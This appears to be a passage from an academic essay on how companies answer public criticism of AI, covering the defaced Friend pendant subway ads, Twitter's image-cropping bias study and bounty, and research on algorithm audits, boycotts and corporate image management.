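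In September 2025 the company put up mostly white posters across the New York subway. Dupré's *New Yorkers Are Defacing This AI Startup's Million-Dollar Ad Campaign* lists more than 11,000 advertisements in subway cars, 1,000 platform posters and 130 street-level panels. In one slogan, the company promised that the pendant would never bail on dinner plans. Within days, passengers were tearing the posters down or writing on them. "Befriend something alive," one person wrote, and others warned of surveillance or of chatbots encouraging suicide.

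Schiffmann, who was 22, seemed delighted by the vandalism. He told Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the ‘friend.com’ AI necklace ads with graffiti*, that it had been part of the plan and that "the audience completes the work". Rita Raley had made a similar point about tactical media, in which spectators complete a work by remembering it. Schiffmann also posed for photographs in front of the defaced posters. "The picture of the billboard is the billboard," he said, according to Tangermann (2025), in *Cocky AI CEO Does Photoshoot in Front of His Subway Ads*.

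### Did he plan it?

Schiffmann told Adweek that he knew New Yorkers hated AI more than people elsewhere in the country, so he bought advertisements with plenty of white space "so that they would socially comment on the topic". afaqs!'s *AI startup Friend’s New York subway ad blitz met with vandalism, backlash* repeats the quotation.

The white space fits Schiffmann's story, but it would also fit an ordinary minimalist design. Wright (2026) reports in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* that the company used the same spare style in Los Angeles, Chicago and Paris, so the design can't have been only a response to New York's hostility. Schiffmann's explanation shows how he wants people to see the campaign, but he gave it after the graffiti appeared, when claiming to have planned it was more flattering than admitting surprise. A message from before the launch asking his designers to leave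 room for graffiti would be much better evidence.

Some people suspected the company of writing some of the graffiti itself, because identical phrases appeared on several posters. Schiffmann denied this. The repetition is weak evidence, since photographs of the posters were widely shared on social media and people copy slogans they like.

A later gathering made protest even harder to distinguish from promotion. Schiffmann posted a picture of a flyer, written as if by the pendant, that challenged New Yorkers to meet it and told them to "bring your markers". People came and scribbled on a Friend banner, and Schiffmann flew in overnight to join them. He told The Verge, whose report appears in techyes' *Friend ai device subway ad protest nyc*, that he had no part in planning the event. The organisers said they had invited him. If both accounts are right, his critics organised an event that he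 could use for publicity, and the company's only expense was his travel.

He eventually stopped enjoying the attention. Futurism's *CEO Who Plastered AI Ads All Over Subway System Afraid to Talk* quotes him saying he was "tired of talking to New Yorkers".

### Did it pay?

The campaign cost about $1 million, a large sum for a company that had raised around $7 million. By 1 October 2025 Friend had sold some 3,000 pendants and taken in roughly $348,000, Roytburg reports, and Schiffmann admitted that he didn't have much money left. Even if the $129 pendants had cost nothing to make, Friend would have had to sell about 7,750 more to recover the cost of the posters, more than twice the number it had already sold.

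Those sales figures don't show whether the graffiti helped, because they include every order since the pendant first went on sale but, at most, the campaign's first few weeks. Later evidence is discouraging for the company but vague. Sacra's *Built-In AI Beats Dedicated Pendant* describes a shift towards a chatbot on Friend's website in October 2025, and The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that the pendant has struggled to sell in any meaningful volume. Schiffmann could get a better answer by comparing weekly orders from New York with those from a similar city that had no posters.

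He might reply that sales weren't the point. He told Roytburg that he had "purchased the zeitgeist" and that heavy use of the pendant cost him an unfathomable amount of money. A start-up can also use fame to attract investors. But his satisfaction isn't evidence that the plan worked, because he says that sales, anger and even a future lawsuit are all welcome, which leaves no outcome he would count as failure.

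### Did the pendant change?

Friend's clearest product change was a response to complaints from users and reviewers, not to the writing on its posters. They disliked the AI's personality, which the company had modelled on Schiffmann's own, and he said he had "lobotomized" it in response. These critics had tried the pendant and wanted it to be a better companion, while the people writing on the posters thought it shouldn't be a companion at all.

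In July 2026 Friend released a new version of its pendant that could speak. It cost $249, almost double the old price, and deleted its stored information about its owner after 30 days unless the owner paid $9.99 a month. Popa (2026), in *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*, found that the objections about privacy and dependence hadn't changed. The company also made a new pledge never to issue an update that erases a pendant's identity. If anything, this makes the dependence worse, because it encourages owners to think of the pendant as someone they could lose.

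Critics had also worried about the terms of use that Roytburg examined, which let the company collect face and voice data and train AI on it. Schiffmann said Friend wasn't doing so and had included the clause as legal cover. Testimony alone can't settle this claim either, because nobody outside the company can see what happens to the recordings.

So far, Friend's response to the graffiti has been image-only, and unusually open about it. Most companies in that position at least say they are listening, but Schiffmann used the criticism as advertising without pretending to agree with it. When the new version came out, Campbell (2026), in *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse*, still found "the same off-putting ideas about how humans should use AI". Friend's response is the purest recuperation among these cases if recuperation only requires a company to turn criticism to its own use.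 Nobody has shown that doing so was profitable.

The people who wrote on the ads may also have achieved something. Passengers who had never heard of the pendant saw the slogan and the objection together, in a space Friend had paid for. Some may have bought one out of curiosity, and the graffiti may have put others off. We can't judge which was more common from social media posts, because furious and amused people post more than indifferent ones.

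### Advertisements for nothing

Comedians Harris Alterman and Dave Ross mocked AI advertising without promoting a product. They invented ten technology companies, printed advertisements for them on vinyl and hung the ads in the subway. One, for cutlery.ai, read, "What if forks were spoons?" *Fake AI ads in the West 4th Street subway station unite commuters* (Li, 2026) reports that a video of the pair putting up the ads in June 2026 gained five million views.

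Nobody could use this work for publicity as Schiffmann used the graffiti, because cutlery.ai was not a real company. But no company had to answer it either. Passengers who wrote "surveillance" on a Friend poster were accusing a particular company of something it could stop doing, whereas Alterman said he only wanted to know whether other people felt as confused and angry as he did about the real advertisements.

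## Statistics and surveys: how companies answer public criticism

Even a well-documented case can't show how often companies change in response to criticism, so some researchers have collected dozens or hundreds of cases to look for patterns. Their studies cover campaigns, audits and boycotts, but include little about art.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied why organisations stop developing or using an algorithm because of the harm it does or might do. They searched research articles, the web and three public databases of AI incidents, and asked activists and academics for more examples. A case qualified if the owner had abandoned the algorithm or critics had called on them to do so. They then chose 40 cases that covered a range of fields and had enough public documents for a timeline. Owners had abandoned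 the algorithm in 24 of these cases.

This doesn't mean that 60% of such campaigns succeed, because the researchers stopped adding cases once new ones suggested no new themes. That is a sensible way to learn how campaigns work, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed. The researchers also counted an algorithm as abandoned even if only one customer had dropped it. Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction program PredPol, for example, but its maker still had contracts with dozens of American cities. A month later the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing".

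Johnson and colleagues divide a typical campaign into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

- Discovery: people learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out crime-prediction software for more than a year before the public heard about it.
- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home care nurses helped them estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
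- Dissemination: critics spread the evidence through protests, social media and the press.
- Dialogue: the owner answers them, sometimes only after months or years.
- Decision: the owner repairs the algorithm, abandons it or changes nothing, unless a court or a new law decides first.
- Death: the owner stops using the algorithm and may or may not make up for the harm.

Outside criticism seems to matter most when many people hear it. Oregon had spent four years on a program that predicted child maltreatment, and dropped it two weeks after an Associated Press story about such tools. Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, though few publicly explained why. Forcing owners to act through the courts took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people with disabilities spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home care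 budgets.

The researchers write that highly visible criticism was "significantly more likely" to get a timely response, but they report no statistical test, and 40 hand-picked cases couldn't support one. It is also unclear whether visibility led to the responses, because a response from the owner makes a story more visible.

Algorithms in consumer products were abandoned faster than those that organisations used on people who might not know about them. This matters for art because an artist can easily build a work around a phone app but not around a program that only social workers can open. None of the 40 cases concerns an artwork, but one closely resembles the invented door scanner. Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn worked with a legal group to oppose their landlord's plan to control the entrance with facial recognition, and the landlord gave up the plan in 2019. They objected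 before anything was installed, so the landlord could not respond by improving an error rate or offering a repair.

The study provides little evidence about repairs because it looked for campaigns to abandon an algorithm. Repairs are also easier to miss than withdrawals. Suppose critics complain about 100 algorithms, and the owners withdraw 20, quietly repair 40 and leave 40 alone. Researchers might hear of all 20 withdrawals but only five repairs and 15 of the unchanged algorithms. Withdrawals would then make up half of the known cases and repairs one in eight, although the owners repaired twice as many algorithms as they withdrew.

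Withdrawing an algorithm may give critics only part of what they wanted. Most owners in the study didn't revisit the decisions their algorithms had already made. Employers, for instance, didn't reconsider rejected job applications. British exam boards were an exception. After students protested against grades that an algorithm had assigned in 2020, the boards replaced them with grades based on teachers' assessments.

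### Twitter's automatic crop

One of the 24 abandoned systems was the software that cropped photographs on Twitter. The company introduced it in 2018 to make pictures in the timeline a consistent size. A model trained on records of where people look gave each part of a picture a score, and Twitter cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague on Twitter. The site's cropped preview kept showing Madland, who is white, even after he swapped their positions. Other users then ran their own tests, many using a picture with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The crop seemed to favour McConnell in every layout, according to Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*.

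Twitter replied within two weeks in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The company said its own tests had not shown racial or gender bias, but admitted that it should have published them. It also promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to let people see how a picture would look before they posted it.

Twitter's early tests may have been too small. The company put two faces in one picture, recorded which one the software chose, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. With 200 trials, chance alone can easily move the result by seven percentage points in either direction. Three Twitter researchers later ran 10,000 trials for each comparison, which reduced that margin to one point, and found a preference that the first tests could easily have missed.

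| Comparison | Whom the software chose more often | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

Fair cropping would have chosen each group 50% of the time. Users had also complained that the software focused on women's bodies. The researchers found that only about three crops in 100 missed the head, for both men and women, and that these mostly focused on details such as the numbers on sports shirts.

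*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) explains why small differences in score had large effects. If one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.49, the software picks the first every time, so everyone who posts that picture gets the same crop.

The racial preference also depended on the test setup. When the software scored each portrait separately, its preference among men switched from white to Black. Yee and colleagues suspect the preference for white people came partly from contrast with the background, because most of their portraits had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. An independent user who ran 92 trials with faces on a white background had found a preference for Black people. Yee and colleagues call their explanation speculative and say that it wouldn't excuse the disparity anyway.

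They recommended removing the crop instead of correcting it. Even a perfectly balanced model would determine how people appeared in their own posts, so equal scores wouldn't give users the say they complained of lacking. Powles and Nissenbaum had feared that work on bias would distract people from asking whether to build a system at all. In this case, an internal study of bias led the researchers to ask that question and conclude that the system shouldn't be built.

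Twitter began testing uncropped pictures in its phone apps in March 2021 and had given them to everyone who used those apps by 19 May, when it published *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). In that publication, the company concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people" and thanked users for their criticism. The users' influence is unusually clear because Twitter promised the change within days of their tests, before finishing its larger study, and named their complaints as the reason.

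But the change was incomplete. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) says that Twitter "partly shut down" the software. That September, in a text that Predictive Analytics World reposted, Twitter said that photographs of standard proportions now appeared uncropped in the main timeline on phones, and that it was working on further improvements. Twitter had therefore restricted the cropping, and Johnson and colleagues were generous to count this as a complete abandonment. Twitter probably also gave up little by making the change, because it didn't sell the crop and users liked the full pictures.

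### Paying people to find more bias

Twitter then invited outsiders to look for other faults in the cropping software. Its *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) ran for a week from 30 July, and anyone could enter. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the company gave participants the code and paid $7,000 in prizes. The idea came from bug bounties, in which companies reward people who report security flaws.

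The winning entry showed that the software favoured slim, young faces with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the next two entries showed that it disadvantaged people with white or grey hair and favoured English writing over Arabic. Twitter's own study had already found that the software favoured white people and women, but it hadn't tested for weight, age or language. Kyra Yee, who co-wrote the study, told Tech Brew that it was "pretty limited in scope" and had reduced race to Black and white.

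The bounty is a paid version of the home improvement that Lovink and Rossiter described, but Twitter had already decided to use the cropping software less, so the findings could do little to improve it. For prizes that totalled less than many engineers earn in a month, Twitter learned what such tests miss and received a good deal of favourable publicity. Both sides may have benefited, since the winners wanted people to know about the faults and Twitter presented their findings in public.

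Zoom also responded to Madland's pictures, which he had posted because the video-call company's virtual background feature worked badly for his colleague. After the post went viral, Zoom invited Madland to a call, and he wrote afterwards that he had no reason to doubt that the company was serious about fixing the problem. Johnson and colleagues point out that when such conversations are private, nobody else knows what the company has promised. Twitter, by contrast, published its figures and code, so outsiders could check its claims.

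Twitter's openness depended on a small group of employees and didn't last. The ethics team that had worked on the study and run the bounty lost most of its members in November 2022, when Elon Musk cut the company's staff after buying it.

### Which audits get results?

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, compared the effects of audits by different kinds of organisation. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences. Outside universities, they examined reports and web pages from a much smaller number of organisations, including those in the table, two regulators and three law firms.

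| Who did the audit | What the reviewers examined | Effects they found |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 341 studies | Often unclear, with some press coverage and occasional repairs |
| Journalists | ProPublica and The Markup | New legislation, legal action, and changed or abolished systems |
| Civil society | Six organisations | Court victories, moratoriums and withdrawals |
| Consulting agencies | Three agencies | Mostly unclear |
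| Consultants reporting on Google and Facebook | One report for each company | Some changes to a product, and promises of others |

Birhane and colleagues concluded that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. One investigation led to the end of a liver transplant policy that had favoured rich patients in cities. Academic audits rarely came with a demand for a specific change. In abstracts of the studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability. Gender Shades was one of the few academic audits that led to product changes.

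The ranking is less reliable than it looks. The reviewers picked two of the most prominent news outlets for this work but included hundreds of ordinary academic papers, so they compared some of the best journalism with average scholarship. News outlets also tend to report what their stories achieved, whereas an academic paper is published before anyone has responded to it. And the reviewers counted press coverage as impact, which journalists achieve simply by publishing.

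Their practical advice is more convincing because it agrees with what happened after Gender Shades. Auditors are more likely to get a response if they name a particular company and say what it should do. Many artists name a company without saying what it should do. Simon Weckert, for example, named Google Maps in his traffic jam piece but didn't ask Google for anything.

The review has no category for art, although it lists film-making and photography among the methods of groups that monitor border technology. Artists' work can also be counted under other categories. The review attributes Microsoft's withdrawal of its celebrity face dataset to a Financial Times investigation, which relied on research by Adam Harvey, the artist who had traced the dataset. In a count like this one, the result would appear under journalism, with no record of Harvey's part in it.

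### The nearest study to critical art

Nobody seems to have measured how companies in general respond to critical AI art. Li and colleagues come closest, because one of the four cases they compared was *ImageNet Roulette*. They collected 17,984 tweets discussing possible bias in an algorithm, sorted 1,800 by hand according to what each tweet contributed, and then trained software to sort the rest.

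| Case | Tweets | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's crop | 11,323 | Twitter studied the crop and restricted it |
| *ImageNet Roulette* | 2,813 | ImageNet announced the removal of 600,000 images |
| Apple Card, a credit card that seemed to give men higher limits | 2,408 | A New York regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |
| Portrait AI, an app that made people of colour look white | 1,440 | The developer apologised and promised a fix, but had not delivered one when the study appeared |

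About 52% of the tweets about the artwork *ImageNet Roulette* shared evidence, usually the label that the software had given the user. Only 10% of the tweets about Twitter's crop did so, while 69% were emotional reactions. The artwork evidently led people to share examples, but it was worse at getting them to explain the fault. Only 0.14% of its tweets, or about four, proposed a reason for what the software did, perhaps because the artists had already supplied one.

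Li and colleagues suggest that emotional and widely shared tweets can matter more than careful testing, because they attract journalists and officials. Their cases fit this idea. Portrait AI had little press coverage and no celebrity critics, and its developer only apologized. But four famous cases can't establish the pattern, and Portrait AI's single developer may have had less money for a repair than Twitter did.

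The study is weakest on the case that involves art. It says that the images disappeared from ImageNet "as a result of the project", although ImageNet's team had begun the work a year before the artwork went online. Its data cover only what users wrote, so they can't show why the images were removed.

### What boycotted companies do

Sociologists and economists have studied protest against companies for much longer than anyone has studied protest against AI. In *Keeping Up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts that activists announced between 1990 and 2005. They tracked what they call prosocial claims, in which a company advertises its good works or its commitment to accepted values. Boycotted companies made significantly more of these claims after the announcement, especially when the boycott got a lot of press coverage, when they had a good reputation to protect,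 and when they had made many such claims before. McDonnell and King think the companies were trying to dilute the bad news.

This is the best statistical evidence that companies polish their image under attack, but it doesn't show that they do nothing else. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) found that boycotted companies were more likely to make concessions when the boycott got a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already declined. Press coverage therefore encouraged both image-polishing and real concessions. A company that responds to criticism by boasting about its charity work may also have met its critics' demands.

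A concession can be an empty promise, so it is better to measure conduct directly. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compares wages before and after the 1990s campaigns against working conditions in Indonesian factories, both in the factories that activists targeted and in others. Real wages rose much more in the targeted factories. Investment and profits fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but the researchers found no significant effect on employment.

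The fall in profits matters for Lovink and Rossiter's argument that companies gain from their critics, because these companies changed their conduct and lost money by it. This may be because a pay rise costs money every month, whereas a more accurate face scanner can attract new customers. We would therefore expect AI companies to agree to fix their products more readily than they grant other demands, and their critics to find it harder to tell a concession from an ordinary product update.

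Steps a company takes to protect its image can also change its conduct over time, in ways that help its critics. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009 in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*. Companies that activists frequently targeted tended to defend themselves by setting up bodies to manage social issues, such as a board committee. These bodies gave independent monitors more power inside the company, and the company then became more receptive to later challenges.

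Activists don't choose their targets at random, which is a problem for all of these studies. They prefer large, well-known companies, which issue more publicity and have more to lose than small ones. Comparing a company with its own past partly corrects for these differences. But if activists target a company just as a scandal breaks, its managers may be responding to the scandal and would have done so without a boycott.

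### Policies that nobody carries out

Organisation scholars use the term "decoupling" for a gap between declared policy and actual practice. In the classic explanation, from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), organisations adopt the rules society expects of them in order to look legitimate, but keep those rules apart from their work because following them can get in the way. Ethics washing can be a form of decoupling, though decoupling doesn't require intent to deceive.

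In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) added that an organisation can carry out a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. The door scanner's maker might promise to test every update for bias and never run the tests. It might also run every test and publish the results, yet tenants could still get stuck outside because the test photographs were unlike those taken in a dark doorway in winter.

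Outsiders often can't tell even whether a company has done what it promised. After a civil rights audit, Facebook committed to a new advertising system, but Birhane and colleagues found no information on whether it had made the changes. Public bodies are easier to check because people can request their records. New York's police denied ever having a relationship with the face-recognition company Clearview AI, but documents later revealed a formal one that included a trial agreement. Private companies rarely have to release such documents, so studies that rely on public sources probably miss many of the gaps between what companies say and what they do.

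### Do good works buy trust?

*The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) reports experiments on whether good works improve a company's image. They improved it when people thought the company's motives were sincere, made no difference when the motives were unclear, and harmed it when people thought the company was insincere. People became more suspicious when a company spent more on advertising its good works than on the works themselves.

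In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), the marketing scholars Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed people a company's statement about its responsibility and a report that it had behaved differently. People judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the bad behaviour than when it came after. This gives companies an unfortunate reason to wait until critics expose a scandal and then promise to improve, because a company that publishes an ethics charter early risks looking more hypocritical if it later behaves badly.

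Neither experiment concerned AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that outsiders don't regard AI companies' internal audits as credible or independent, partly because the companies rarely publish the results. This suggests that a company gains little trust by saying it has checked its own system.

No experiment seems to have tested whether sponsoring art makes people trust an AI company, or what happens when artists accuse it of art washing. Researchers could easily run one by dividing 900 people at random into three groups and giving them all the same description of a company. One group would read only the description, the second would also read about an exhibition the company had paid for, and the third would read about the exhibition and a letter of complaint from its artists. If 40% of the first group trusted the company, 50%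 of the second and 35% of the third, the exhibition would have raised trust, but the letter would have left the company less trusted than if it had never sponsored any art.
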